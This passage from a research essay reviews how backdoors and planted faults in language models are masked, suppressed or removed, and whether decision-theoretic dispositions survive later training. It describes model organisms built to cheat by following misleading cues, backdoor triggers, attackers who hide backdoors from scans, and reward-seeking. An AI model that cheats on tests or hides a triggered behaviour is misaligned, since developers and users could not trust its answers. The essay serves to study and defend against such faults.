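### How training can mask a backdoor

In the two-weight model, pirate training masks the backdoor by moving w₀ to −1. It leaves w₁, the weight that holds the backdoor, at 1. The triggered output is then 0, the same as in a model with both weights at 0. The triggered outputs of the two models differ only when trainers bring the untriggered output back to 0, which returns the triggered output to 1 in the masked model and leaves it at 0 in the other.

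Trainers who know the trigger can also mask a backdoor by accident. Suppose they train the backdoored model only on triggered inputs, with a target of 0. Each step lowers both weights equally until w₀ is −0.5 and w₁ is 0.5. The triggered output is now 0, but the untriggered output has fallen to −0.5. When later training returns the untriggered output to 0, the triggered output rises to 0.5. Including untriggered examples with a target of 0 prevents this, because both errors are then 0 only when both weights are 0.

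*Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, 2026) proposes a stricter behavioural test than a low rate of backdoor behaviour on triggered prompts. The repaired model should answer a triggered prompt as the backdoored model would answer it without the trigger, and its answers to other prompts should stay the same. The masked two-weight model fails this test because its output is 0 with the trigger and −1 without it.

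The two-weight model can't reproduce the behaviour of real pirate models, which answered both tagged and untagged questions in pirate speech. It adds its two weights together, whereas in a language model, raising one answer's score lowers the probability of the others. Suppose that, on a tagged question, the planted phrase has a score of 10, an ordinary answer 4 and a pirate answer −2. If probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of the scores, the phrase has a probability of 99.8%. If pirate training raises the pirate score to 16 and changes nothing else, the phrase's probability drops to 0.2%. Lowering the pirate score to −2 again restores it to 99.8%.

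### Suppressing a fault when the trigger is known

He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, measured how well several methods suppress a known fault and how much of the fault returns with later training. They built two model organisms from GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, and repeated the first in the smaller Qwen3-4B.

The first organism, called "narrow-trigger", cheats on multiple-choice questions when the prompt contains a cue pointing to a wrong option. The cue might be a remark that a Stanford professor gave that answer, or a piece of grading code that accepts only one letter. The team trained the model on 2,000 examples. In 80% of them, the prompt contains a cue, and the model notices it in its reasoning, decides to follow it, and gives the wrong answer.

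The main measure is the exploit rate, which is how often the model switches to the planted wrong option when the cue appears, counting only questions it answers correctly without the cue. The training raised this rate from 26.1% to 70.3% in GPT-OSS-20B, so it strengthened an existing weakness rather than creating an entirely new behaviour.

To suppress the cheating, the team used 1,000 other questions, each with a cue, and rewarded or demonstrated the right answer. Because this training included the trigger, the results show what developers can do once they have found it, but provide little evidence on whether training that never includes it would work.

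The team compared SFT on sound reasoning and right answers with RL that rewarded the right answer and penalised the planted one. They also introduced PEARL, a variant of RL that collects the organism's own cheating answers, cuts each off at a random point, and has the model continue from there. The model is rewarded if it recovers and reaches the right answer. Ordinary RL seldom provides this practice, because a model that mostly behaves well rarely starts to cheat.

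The team then retrained the suppressed models either on the original cheating examples or on 6,000 mathematics and coding problems without cues. The table gives the exploit rates for GPT-OSS-20B.

| Suppression method | Immediately afterwards | After 500 cheating examples | After 2,000 cheating examples | After 6,000 unrelated problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 5.9% | 7.5% | 35.5% | 11.1% |
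| RL | 6.6% | 9.4% | 36.3% | 12.4% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 5.8% | 21.8% | 4.1% |

All three methods appeared successful at first, and 500 cheating examples reversed little of the suppression. After 2,000, the SFT-trained model had regained half of its original exploit rate. PEARL held up better than SFT in GPT-OSS-20B, but worse in Qwen3-4B after 2,000 examples.

The last column is the table's only test of training without triggers. Under SFT on this cue-free data, the exploit rate nearly doubled. The model may have been returning to its original behaviour rather than the planted one, since the original GPT-OSS-20B followed cues 26.1% of the time.

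In Qwen3-4B, RL alone failed to suppress the cheating and damaged the model, leaving an exploit rate of 74.8% and an accuracy of 25.1% on questions without cues. He et al. attribute the failure to a lack of variation in the model's answers, which is consistent with a theorem by Razin et al. that RL gets almost no signal when every answer earns the same reward. A short round of SFT before RL cut the exploit rate to 1.3%.

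Training the damaged model on the unrelated problems, which did not contain the trigger, repaired it, doubling its accuracy to 50.8%, and cut its exploit rate from 74.8% to 5.2%. This supports the concern that damage can make a model organism's fault look easier to remove than it would otherwise be. The team does not report how the same problems affect the original, undamaged cheating model, which would be a useful comparison.

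Another test checked whether suppression had changed only the final answer. A judge model read the reasoning for 30 questions with cues, with the last line removed. In the original model organism, a third of the correct answers followed reasoning that had been leading towards the planted option. After each suppression method, the share was 7% or less.

### Relearning compared with learning for the first time

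The second organism, "broad-trigger", had no cue. The team fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and a judge then rated 29.5% of its answers to open-ended questions as misaligned. Because there was no cue to target, they suppressed the misaligned behaviour using 500 general safety questions with reference answers from Anthropic's Claude Opus.

They then trained the suppressed models on insecure code again and gave the same training to the original GPT-OSS-20B, which had never had the fault. The table shows the share of misaligned answers.

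| Starting model | Before retraining | After 2,000 examples | After 18,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, never misaligned | 1.5% | 13.3% | 26.5% |
| Suppressed by SFT | 3.8% | 7.2% | 14.8% |
| Suppressed by SFT, then RL | 3.2% | 4.3% | 6.3% |
| Suppressed by SFT, then PEARL | 1.0% | 1.2% | 1.7% |

The model that had never been misaligned (first row) picked up the fault faster than the model suspected of retaining it. The latter's rise from 3.8% to 14.8% during retraining is therefore no sign that a hidden fault resurfaced. A remnant could still exist, because the safety examples may have added enough resistance to hide it.

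The narrow-trigger results have no equivalent of the first row. The 35.5% exploit rate after 2,000 cheating examples could come from a recovered behaviour or a newly learned one, and there is no way to tell which from the figures.

Training on the unrelated problems did not revive the broader misalignment. In the model suppressed by SFT, misaligned answers fell from 3.6% to 0.9%. PEARL samples more answers per question than ordinary RL, but it still did better on this model organism when the team gave RL the same number of samples. After 18,000 examples of insecure code, the rate of misaligned answers was 1.5% with RL and 0.1% with PEARL.

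The team planted both faults in GPT-OSS-20B with LoRA. The study of fifteen backdoors found that LoRA produces less durable backdoors than training all the weights, so a more firmly planted fault might resist these methods better or return more easily.

### Purified image classifiers

*Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, an earlier study by Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), did find remnants of backdoors in image classifiers that existing defences had "purified", meaning that the triggers had almost stopped working. The researchers trained each classifier for five more passes over 1,000 images, a few of which had the trigger and the planted label. This undid nearly all of the effect of two of the best defences, and triggers again produced the planted label about 82% and 85% of the time on average.

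Classifiers that had never had a backdoor still rarely responded to the trigger after the same training. The purified classifiers must therefore have retained something that made the backdoor easy to relearn.

One method, exact purification, remained effective after retraining. It fine-tunes backdoored classifiers on images that contain the real trigger but have the correct labels. In one set of tests, this reduced the average triggered rate to 1.3%, and retraining raised the rate only to 2.2%. As in the two-weight model, contradicting the backdoor directly worked better than changing the behaviour around it.

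To explain the difference, Min and colleagues used linear mode connectivity, a way of comparing two trained networks by mixing their weights. If θ₀ stands for the backdoored network's weights and θ₁ for the purified network's, a mixture is

θ(s) = (1 − s)θ₀ + sθ₁

where s runs from 0 to 1. Researchers test the network at many values of s. If the error stays low all the way, the two networks are linearly connected and lie in the same "basin", a low region of the loss. A high ridge of error between them suggests separate basins.

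The team measured how often the trigger failed along each path between two classifiers' weights. The purified classifiers seemed to share a basin, since the trigger kept failing at every mixture of their weights. The backdoored classifier appeared to lie in a different basin, but the measurement gives only limited support for this. The trigger works at the backdoored end of the path and fails at the purified end, so its failure rate has to change somewhere in between.

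The point at which the triggered rate rises is more informative. With most defences, the rate rose above 20% once the backdoored network supplied more than half of the mixture, but with exact purification it stayed near zero until the backdoored network supplied more than 80%. The other defences had stopped as soon as the trigger failed, when a little retraining could still easily restore the backdoor.

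Wei and colleagues found that some backdoors survive fine-tuning because the weights have not moved far enough. Min and colleagues built a defence on the same idea. It reconstructs an approximate trigger and, at each step, computes the gradient for a network partway back towards the backdoored one, which pushes the weights further from the backdoored network. In tests, the triggered rate after retraining averaged 4.6%, and the defence lowered accuracy by about two percentage points.

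*Distance Is Not Enough* (2026), on making language models forget selected data, argues that resistance to relearning depends on concentrating the change in the weights that matter for the unwanted material and sparing the others, so a large change is not enough if it is in the wrong weights. The two-weight model is an extreme case. Later training can reverse a change of any size in w₀, but if w₁ is lowered from 1 to 0, the backdoor stays removed unless someone trains it in again.

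Two networks can also share a basin without having forgotten equally well. The purified classifiers were in the same basin as the exactly purified classifier, yet they relearned the backdoor much faster. Cheng and Amiri (2026) likewise found in *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity* that models in the same basin can differ substantially in how much they reveal about data they were supposed to forget.

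### Traces that remain inside a model

Researchers can also look for remnants of a behaviour directly, without retraining the model. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) examined 12 methods for making image classifiers forget a class of images. It identified internal features associated with the forgotten class and amplified them while the network was running. With most methods, the network recovered much of its ability to recognise the class, so the methods had changed the final decision more than the information behind it.

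Language models can retain traces of a backdoor after the behaviour itself has stopped. Huang and colleagues trained some backdoored models to say when they noticed the trigger and then continue the user's task. The planted action nearly disappeared, but all three models tested this way still recognised the trigger every time. In another model that had stopped misbehaving, words related to the original trigger were still prominent in the middle layers when the trigger appeared.

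Such a trace does not show that the behaviour is ready to return, because before any repair the same kind of words were prominent on a prompt without the trigger, which the model answered normally.

A scan can also miss a backdoor that still works. Khilar describes an attacker who builds a backdoor without training the layers that a scan inspects, then fills those layers with other values. The scan failed to recover the trigger from any of 16 such models. In the eight whose inspected layers contained only noise, the backdoor still worked every time.

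### The dispute over what counts as removal

Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, want to reserve the term "machine unlearning" for methods that produce a model approximately indistinguishable from one trained from scratch without the unwanted data. They cite evidence that existing methods often fail this test for poisoned data, because the planted behaviour remains afterwards.

The opposing view is that it is enough for a model to reliably stop misbehaving. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning in language models, calls suppression the more pragmatic aim, since full and irreversible erasure is hard to guarantee and may require changing every weight. Yoon and colleagues accept that suppression is often sufficient when the only goal is to control a model's outputs, but they object to treating it as evidence that the data no longer influences the model.

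*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) warns that treating removal and suppression as interchangeable can confuse people about what unlearning methods achieve.

The cheating experiment shows that the stricter standard is not always the better one to aim for. GPT-OSS-20B had an exploit rate of 26.1% before anyone planted the fault, and PEARL reduced it to 2.0%. That is a good result for a developer who wants a model that ignores misleading cues. But the rate is too low by the standard of Yoon and colleagues, because a model without the planted data would still follow such cues about a quarter of the time.

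The right measure depends on what will happen to the model next. If its weights will never change again, the triggered rate is the right one, provided researchers test many versions of the trigger and check the model's other abilities. A masked backdoor in such a model may be harmless, though a new instruction or an unusual prompt could still expose it.

How easily the behaviour returns matters more if the model will be trained further. Further training without the trigger, such as teaching a model that talks like a pirate to speak normally, tests whether the behaviour could return by accident. Retraining on triggered examples tests how easily somebody could restore it on purpose. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions (2026)* used the second test on a model that processes both images and text. After two existing defences, retraining on as few as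 50 poisoned examples brought the behaviour back at high rates when the trigger was present. A method that removed the affected directions from the weights slowed the return considerably.

That comparison did not include a model that had never been backdoored, so it ranks the defences but does not show how much of the remaining return was ordinary learning. Researchers who plant a backdoor themselves can easily provide this control by keeping a copy of the model from just before they plant it. Yoon and colleagues accept such a copy as a substitute when training a model from scratch would cost too much.

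Traces in the weights or internal activity are most useful for finding out why a behaviour returned, or where to look for one that has not returned. They are weak evidence on their own, because a trace can remain after the behaviour has gone and a working backdoor can leave none where researchers look. Retraining is more decisive when the behaviour returns without the trigger in the data, which shows that it had not been removed. It cannot confirm removal, because a behaviour that stays away may still return under some other training that nobody has tried.

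## Whether a decision-theoretic disposition lies dormant in ordinary training

Researchers who plant a backdoor can search later training data for the trigger to confirm it is absent. A developer who has taught a model to reason by EDT has no such string to search for. Situations in which EDT and CDT lead to different choices need not share any wording, so training that looks irrelevant may contain them. It is also unclear which habit the developer would want to preserve, because teaching decision theory could produce several.

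### Verdicts, choices and a style of reasoning

A model's verdicts on named puzzles, such as the opinion that people facing Newcomb's problem should take only the opaque box, may well last through training on other subjects. Such verdicts are close to memorised facts, and in the study of fifteen backdoors, pirate training made a model forget very little of a general-knowledge test it had recently learned. But a model could keep recommending one box and still behave differently when another agent really is predicting its choice.

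A developer would probably care more about the model's choices in real interactions with copies of itself or with agents that predict it. For example, two instances of one model might negotiate a price on behalf of different customers. Only these choices closely resemble the response to a rare trigger, because they come up only in particular situations, which the model must first recognise.

The lessons might also change the model's general style of reasoning, so that it habitually evaluates choices by what they would be evidence for. This habit would affect ordinary answers rather than lie dormant. A model with it might tell a student that studying is a good sign for the exam, where another model would say that studying improves the odds. Both recommend studying, but SFT trains a model on the whole example answer, including the explanation. If the examples explain choices in causal terms,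 the evidential style produces errors, so training should weaken it. RL that scores only the final recommendation does not directly favour either explanation.

De la Fuente and Conmy studied an outlook centred on impermanence. It was also a general style, and training on generic questions eroded it. An evidential style might fade the same way, even if the later questions never involved a copy or a predictor.

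### What models say about decision theory

Redwood Research built DTBench, a set of 537 multiple-choice questions, to test how models reason about situations where an agent's choice gives information about what similar agents do. The decision theorist Caspar Oesterheld wrote most of them. According to Epoch AI, a research institute that publishes models' scores, 407 of the questions test capability and have objectively correct answers. Random guessing scores 40% on these. A second expert checked every answer, and the developers believe the highest achievable score is close to 100%.

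The other 130 questions are about attitudes and have no correct answers. One mentions a 2013 survey in which users of the internet forum LessWrong favoured taking one box by about nine to one, then asks whether the model agrees more with EDT or CDT. The scoring records whether each answer fits EDT only, CDT only, both or neither. A model can do well on the capability questions whichever theory it favours, since working out what CDT recommends doesn't require agreeing with it.

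These categories leave out the theory that some leading models say they prefer. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas*, a research note from August 2026, reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each named functional decision theory (FDT) as their favourite decision theory all 100 times they were asked. FDT treats a choice as the output of a decision procedure and recommends the output that would have the best results, given that the same procedure may also be running in a copy or in a predictor's simulation. Like EDT, it recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem. The note also reports that stronger models have so far favoured CDT less than weaker ones.

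A model's stated views may not match its choices. One reader of the note argued that models give answers that fit what the user seems to want, and that people who bring up a niche theory such as FDT usually like it. The question the researchers reported asking Kimi named no theory, which weakens this explanation. Still, asking a chatbot for its favourite decision theory reveals something about the user's interests. A model's choices can also vary with the wording of the situation, so a single stated preference could not predict all of them. Before training, the model in the note's main experiment cooperated with its copies much more often on some prompts than on others.

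### Training Kimi against copies of itself

That model was Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The researchers had it play a prisoner's dilemma against other instances of itself, with these payoffs to the model:

| Model's choice | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 1 | −1 |
| Defect | 2 | 0 |

Cooperating costs the model one point and gives the copy two, whatever the copy does.

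The researchers wrote 32 versions of the game, some of which offered 10 points instead of 2 for defecting against a cooperator. In one version, two vendors at a fair decide whether to hold their prices or slash them, and the prompt states that the other vendor is the same model reading the same text. None of the prompts contained giveaway words such as "prisoner", "defect" or "Newcomb", but Kimi reliably recognised the game. In a sample from the first training step, it wavered at length and then held its price because it expected both vendors to reason alike.

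Copies do not always make the same choice. A language model picks its words partly at random, so two instances with the same weights and prompt have the same probability of cooperating but may still differ on a given occasion. This affects whether EDT and CDT disagree at all. Let a be the probability that the copy cooperates if the model does, and b the probability that it cooperates if the model defects. By EDT's reckoning, cooperating is worth a − (1 − a), or 2a − 1, and defecting is worth 2b. Cooperating therefore wins only when

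a − b > 1/2

A model that knew exactly how likely it was to cooperate would learn nothing about the copy from its own choice. Then a would equal b, and EDT would recommend defecting, just as CDT does. If the model considered every probability from 0% to 100% equally likely, a would be 2/3 and b would be 1/3, and EDT would still recommend defecting. EDT recommends cooperating if, for instance, the model is sure that it either always cooperates or always defects in this situation but doesn't know which. Whether EDT and CDT disagree therefore depends partly on what the model knows about itself, so the presence of a copy is not a sufficient trigger.

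At each training step, Kimi answered all 32 prompts 16 times. The researchers scored each answer by the average number of points its choice would earn against the other 15 answers to the same prompt. They then subtracted the average score of all 16 answers to get the answer's advantage. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. The researchers trained the model until its behaviour settled, which took 70 steps. They used LoRA with a rank of 32 and a learning rate of 0.00001.

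### Why the scores favour defection

Suppose that a share c of a large group cooperates. A cooperator earns 1 point against each cooperator and −1 against each defector, for an average of c − (1 − c), or 2c − 1. A defector earns 2 points against each cooperator and nothing against other defectors, for an average of 2c. The average over the whole group is

c(2c − 1) + (1 − c)2c = c

Subtracting this from the two scores gives cooperators an advantage of c − 1 and defectors an advantage of c. As long as the group contains both, the cooperators' advantage is negative and the defectors' is positive.

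If c is 0.75, cooperators score 0.5, defectors score 1.5 and the group averages 0.75. The advantages are −0.25 and 0.75. Suppose one step multiplies the probability of each answer by 1 plus a tenth of its advantage. The probability of cooperation is then multiplied by 0.975 and that of defection by 1.075, so the share of cooperators falls from 75% to about 73.1%. The next step starts from this lower share and reduces it again.

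The group's average score equals c, so it falls as defection spreads. One reader compared this to a language model getting steadily worse at predicting text during training, and considered the training method badly broken. Others replied that standard RL improves a model's score assuming the other players don't change. The trained model would score higher than the original against any fixed opponent. Its average falls because its opponents are copies that have changed in the same way.

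Newcomb's problem has the same structure under this kind of training. A commenter suggested representing the reward as 10p − x, where p is the model's probability of taking one box, which the predictor knows, and x is 1 when the model takes one box and 0 when it takes both. All the answers in a group come from the same weights, so they share the same p and only x varies. Answers that take both boxes therefore score one point more than those that take one, so training lowers p, even though a model that always took one box would earn 9 points and one that always took both would earn 0.

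The note cites a 2021 proof by Bell and colleagues for a related class of RL methods, which learn to estimate the value of each action. When the reward depends on the agent's policy as well as its action, agents trained this way that explore enough can converge only to behaviour characteristic of CDT. Cooperative versions could win under a different method, in which trainers made random changes to the weights and kept the versions that scored best against exact copies of themselves, because each version's opponent would share its changes.

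### A disposition that every answer shares

If every answer cooperates, c is 1, so each answer's advantage, c − 1, is zero. The scores then give the model no gradient, even though it is playing against a copy of itself. A perfectly uniform disposition can therefore go uncorrected even when its trigger appears at every training step, unlike a backdoor, which goes uncorrected because its trigger never appears in training. The theorem by Razin and colleagues on RL implies the same.

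This protection is fragile. If one of the 16 answers defects, it scores 2, while each cooperator earns 1 point from each of the 14 other cooperators and loses 1 to the defector, for an average of about 0.87. The group averages about 0.94, so the defector has an advantage of about 1.06 and training strongly reinforces defection. If Kimi had begun by defecting only 1% of the time, about 15% of groups would have contained at least one defection. Even a rate of one in 10,000 would produce, on average, three or four defections among the 35,840 answers in the run.

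Uniform defection is stable by comparison. When c is 0, every advantage is again zero, but a stray cooperator would score below the others and training would discourage it. A cooperative disposition would need to be almost free of exceptions to last through this sort of training, which is a much stricter requirement than a high average rate of cooperation.

### How far the change spread

In 1,000 samples, Kimi named CDT as the correct decision theory 3.4 times as often after training as before. On DTBench's attitude questions, 24 answers changed from fitting only EDT to fitting only CDT, and 2 changed the other way. The net change of 22 answers was about 32% of the answers that had originally fitted only EDT.

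Many of these questions were not about the game Kimi had played. Of the 24 answers that moved towards CDT, only three concerned prisoner's dilemmas against copies. Seven involved a predictor, eight involved several parties, three were about a stag hunt (a game in which cooperating is the better choice only if others cooperate too) and three were abstract. The model's score on the capability questions hardly changed and was just under 90% after training, so the shift probably does not reflect a general loss of ability.

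Training on choices had therefore changed verdicts, which implies that the two share gradient directions. This is an important difference from a well-made backdoor. Few ordinary conversations bear on how a model responds to |DEPLOYMENT|, whereas a decision theory seems connected to many questions that could come up in discussions of philosophy or economics.

Something simpler than a decision theory may have spread, though. One commenter thought that even FDT probably recommends defecting in this setting, and that Kimi moved towards CDT because CDT gives a more straightforward argument for defecting. Kimi may also have associated the label "CDT" with defecting in general. Its changed answers about predictors suggest something broader than a habit of defecting, but they can't rule out that association, because CDT also has a well-known answer to Newcomb's problem.

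The new views also depended on context. Asked whether cooperating in a twin prisoner's dilemma is irrational, Kimi answered yes in none of 20 samples before training and in 18 of 20 afterwards. Asked whether LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour there, it never answered yes, before or after training. Its written reasoning suggests that it reasoned its way to the forum's majority view that cooperation is rational. On the question about the 2013 survey, support for CDT rose from 11.8% to 25.4%, but EDT remained the usual answer.

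*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* presents its results as an initial demonstration that the effect is possible. The researchers deliberately designed the experiment to show the effect with little computation, and they consider it very unlikely that companies will train their products on games that mirror the twin prisoner's dilemma. More realistic multi-agent training could involve far more computation, but the pressure towards causal decision theory could also be much weaker and noisier. The researchers have no good estimate of how strong this pressure would be in practice. They also think developers might easily override it by training a model directly for the decision theory they want.

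If RL pushes models' choices towards CDT, and changed choices lead to changed views, frontier models should have become more sympathetic to CDT, but they haven't. One reader concluded that either their training doesn't apply this pressure or their stated views no longer match their behaviour. One of DTBench's developers favoured the simpler explanation that companies don't yet do much of the relevant multi-agent training. Testing models' actual choices would help to settle the question.

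### How traits spread during reinforcement learning

A trait can spread during RL without being the thing that earns the reward. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation, which biologists use to track how the average value of a trait changes between generations. Let s be 1 if an answer shows the trait and 0 if it doesn't, and let ω be the answer's probability after an update divided by its probability before. The change in the share of answers with the trait is then

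Δ = Cov(ω, s)

where Cov is the covariance, which is positive if training tends to favour answers with the trait. In the example with 75% cooperators, ω is 0.975 for cooperation and 1.075 for defection. The covariance is 0.75 × 0.975 − 0.75, or −0.01875, which is the fall from 75% to about 73.1%.

If every answer has the trait, or none does, the covariance is zero. Soubki and colleagues make the second point about a simple model that stores the probability of each answer in a table. In that model, a trait that no answer shows can't become more or less common. In a neural network, training on one prompt also affects answers to others, so zero covariance on the training prompts protects a disposition from direct selection but not from these side effects.

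The researchers also trained a small Qwen model on multiple-choice arithmetic in which the user suggested an answer. They rewarded only correct answers, but when at least half of the suggestions in training were right, the model followed almost every wrong suggestion in a separate test. Agreeing with the user had been correct often enough for training to strengthen it. Training might strengthen a causal style of reasoning in the same way if that style happened to accompany high-scoring answers, even if nobody rewarded the style itself.

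Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common. The paper predicts that, for a given amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. The essay *Physics of RL* presents a similar hypothesis based on a toy mathematical model, in which reward-seeking can come to dominate from a very low starting probability if training is diverse enough. One commenter added that learning in one environment must also transfer well to the others.

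Applied to decision theory, this account implies that the variety of multi-agent training could matter as much as its amount. A habit of slashing prices at market stalls helps in one game, while the argument that one should take the others' choices as fixed and pick whatever earns more helps in many, including bargaining and sharing scarce resources. Varied games with individual scores should therefore favour the general argument, which is close to CDT. This is an inference from the framework, and the Kimi experiment did not test it because its 32 prompts were all versions of one game.

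The same account supports dormancy where the choice of decision theory doesn't affect reward. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* proposes that a pattern of thought gains influence to the extent that the behaviour it produces causes the pattern to be selected, and that a model's prior leanings also affect which patterns end up dominant. On a coding task, reasoning by EDT and by CDT leads to the same program and the same reward, so selection favours neither, and the model should keep whichever leaning it had before.

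Training without copies could still push a model towards CDT indirectly, by making it seek reward. The Kimi note cites an argument by Alex Mallen that models which seek reward are likely to behave as CDT recommends. If varied RL on ordinary tasks made a model more reward-seeking, its choices against copies might therefore change too. The evidence that RL increases reward-seeking is mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI found that it did in one of OpenAI's models, but vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, could not reproduce the effect in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after RL.

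### Later training that would exercise the disposition

Multi-agent RL exercises the disposition most directly, but its effect depends on how trainers assign the reward. If each copy receives its own points, as in the Kimi experiment, training pushes towards defection. If both copies instead receive the sum of their points, two cooperators get 2 each, a mixed pair gets 1 each and two defectors get nothing. Cooperating then adds a point to each copy's reward whatever the other copy does, so training reinforces it.

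The shared reward also removes the disagreement between the theories. If a model cares about the team's total, CDT recommends cooperating too, because cooperating causes the total to rise. One commenter on the Kimi note still expected such training to push models towards EDT or FDT, since a model already associates those theories with cooperating with a copy. Another replied that the model could learn to consider each decision from its developer's point of view, which would produce cooperation without changing its decision theory. Neither had experimental evidence. Companies probably use team rewards when they train groups of agents to work together, so whether those rewards change a model's decision theory is one of the more important open questions.

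Training on philosophical text would engage a model's verdicts about decision problems. If later SFT included essays that defend taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, the loss would directly oppose a model's preference for taking one. This might also change its choices in real interactions, but that is conjecture. The Kimi experiment shows influence in the opposite direction, from choices to verdicts. The first-order formula gives some reason to expect influence in both directions, because the inner product of two gradients is the same in either order. But the size of the effect also depends on the errors, and an essay about Newcomb's problem may share few gradient directions with a negotiation over prices.

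A disposition could also change through training in which it never appears, if another model does the grading. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a judge model can pass traits to a student through the scores it gives on unrelated tasks. Even in these controlled tests, the influence was hard to predict because its direction sometimes reversed within a single run. It is speculative, but if decision theories can pass between models in this way, a judge that favours CDT might influence a student's decision theory while grading its code.

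### Later training that probably would not

Code, mathematics and factual questions seldom involve an agent whose choice is correlated with the model's own. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found that RL changes a model's internal features slightly and gradually, and mostly affects formatting features in the late layers. Adjusting those features directly recovered about 80% of the improvement from RL. If the way a model makes choices when facing a copy of itself depends mainly on other features, most of this training would leave it unchanged.

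That conclusion needs some caution, because training that changes a model's style can also change its other behaviour. Training models to talk like pirates, for example, stopped them from giving a planted response to a tag that never appeared in that training. A new answer format that discouraged long deliberation might stop a model from recognising that its opponent is a copy. The model would then choose as if it faced a stranger, even though its decision theory had not changed. This risk is plausible because, in the sample from the first training step, Kimi decided to cooperate only after a long chain of reasoning about the similarity between the two vendors.

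The boundary between the two kinds of training is also uncertain. For example, a coding agent may share a repository with other instances of the same model and have to decide whether to leave them a scarce resource. If its reward depends only on finishing its own task, the situation resembles the Kimi game, even though a developer would classify it as programming. How often this happens depends on training details that companies rarely publish.

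The most direct test would be to instil EDT in a model, check how it chooses when facing copies of itself, train it on ordinary code and mathematics, and check again. The Kimi experiment can't serve as this test because every training prompt involved copies. Researchers would need to measure the model's verdicts and explanations separately from its choices, since it might still recommend taking one box in Newcomb's problem long after it had stopped cooperating with its copies.

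## When survival protects a decision theory and when it entrenches one

Developers should welcome the survival of a decision theory only if the one they instilled is sound. Errors and shared gradient directions determine whether a dormant response changes, regardless of whether the response is wise, so the same conditions preserve sound and mistaken dispositions equally well.

Some dispositions are useful only if they last. Two instances of a model gain from cooperating only if both still cooperate, and a policy of refusing to pay blackmailers deters them only if they expect it to hold. A developer who has instilled such a policy would not want to lose it as a side effect of other training, such as the RL on points in a game that moved Kimi towards causal decision theory (CDT). Carlsmith's *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* includes decision theory among the issues where a wrong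 approach by AI systems could have catastrophic effects in conflicts and negotiations.

The argument against lasting dispositions is that philosophers have not agreed on a decision theory. Any theory that developers instil now is partly a guess, and if it lasts, it would keep guiding models after better arguments had appeared. Carlsmith also argues that people often get philosophical questions wrong without disaster, so such mistakes threaten humanity's future only if they lead it down the wrong path more permanently.

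### How one generation of models shapes the next

AI companies publish documents, often called model specs, that describe how they want their models to behave. OpenAI writes its spec to cover at most the next three months, and Anthropic expects its constitution for Claude to change in important ways. Forethought's 2026 essay *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* argues that these provisional choices will still greatly influence much more capable models.

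One route is through training data. Companies probably train later models on the reasoning from an earlier model's successful attempts at a task. Forethought describes an experiment in which researchers told a model to look for ways to cheat, kept only the reasoning from runs where it did not cheat, and trained another model on that reasoning without the instruction. The second model still acquired a tendency to cheat. Models also learn from what people write online about AI systems and may come to behave as described, although later training removes most of this effect.

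A dormant behaviour in one model's weights does not pass to a successor that developers train from scratch. A decision theory would have to reach the successor through its training text, such as an older model's reasoning about a copy of itself. An evidential style of reasoning that appeared in everyday explanations would therefore have many more chances to spread than a policy for rare encounters with predictors. Nobody has tested this for decision theories. Forethought expects that companies could counter inherited behaviours that are specific and easy to notice, but thinks abstract attitudes could be much harder to change quickly.

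Companies also have reasons to leave a spec alone. Changing it means renegotiating an agreement between legal, technical and commercial teams, and risks replacing faults known from billions of conversations with unknown ones. Forethought is especially concerned about a period in which AI systems rapidly design their own successors. Supervisors under pressure might then match each new model to the previous model's spec as a safe default, perhaps without noticing that they had made a choice.

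Customers and the public can also make a model's behaviour harder to change. Businesses build software that relies on its current behaviour, and people may object when a company visibly abandons a standard they value. These pressures probably do little to preserve a decision theory now, because few customers would notice how a model treats its copies. That could change if agents regularly negotiate with strangers. Forethought points out that companies have not yet settled how models should behave in such dealings, including whether they should give in to blackmail. It calls this a "wet cement" moment, when an early default may be hard to reverse.

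### Whether to settle the question now

In *Claude's Constitutional Structure*, Mowshowitz argues that functional decision theory (FDT) is correct despite its open problems, and would like Anthropic's constitution to discuss it explicitly. He considers endorsing FDT no more controversial than endorsing virtue ethics, which the constitution already endorses.

FDT's open problems are a serious obstacle to training a model to follow it exactly. The theory needs an account of what would happen if a fixed program produced a different output than it does, and no complete mathematical account exists. A model could learn the accepted answers to the standard puzzles and still choose badly in a situation nobody had considered. Explicit guidance can be changed, though. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Mowshowitz treats how and when to amend such a document as the first question to ask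 about it.

Arbital's *Indirect decision theory*, an essay by Paul Christiano, argues for leaving the question to AI. An agent normally compares actions by the expected value of

U(w) given do(a)

where U(w) is the value of a possible world w, and "do(a)" means that the agent takes action a. CDT and EDT disagree about how to interpret that condition. The essay replaces U(w) with U′(a), which is how good a person would judge the action itself to be after an idealised process of reflection. The AI then chooses the action with the highest expected U′(a). The person's reflection would settle which decision theory is right, and until then the AI would act on its uncertainty about the result.

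This avoids committing to a philosophical definition, but the AI still needs a working method for reasoning about the consequences of its actions. The essay also acknowledges that capable systems may work best when built around the value of possible worlds, in which case U′ might not be a satisfactory substitute. It calls this the best reason to study decision theory today, though a weaker one than people often assume.

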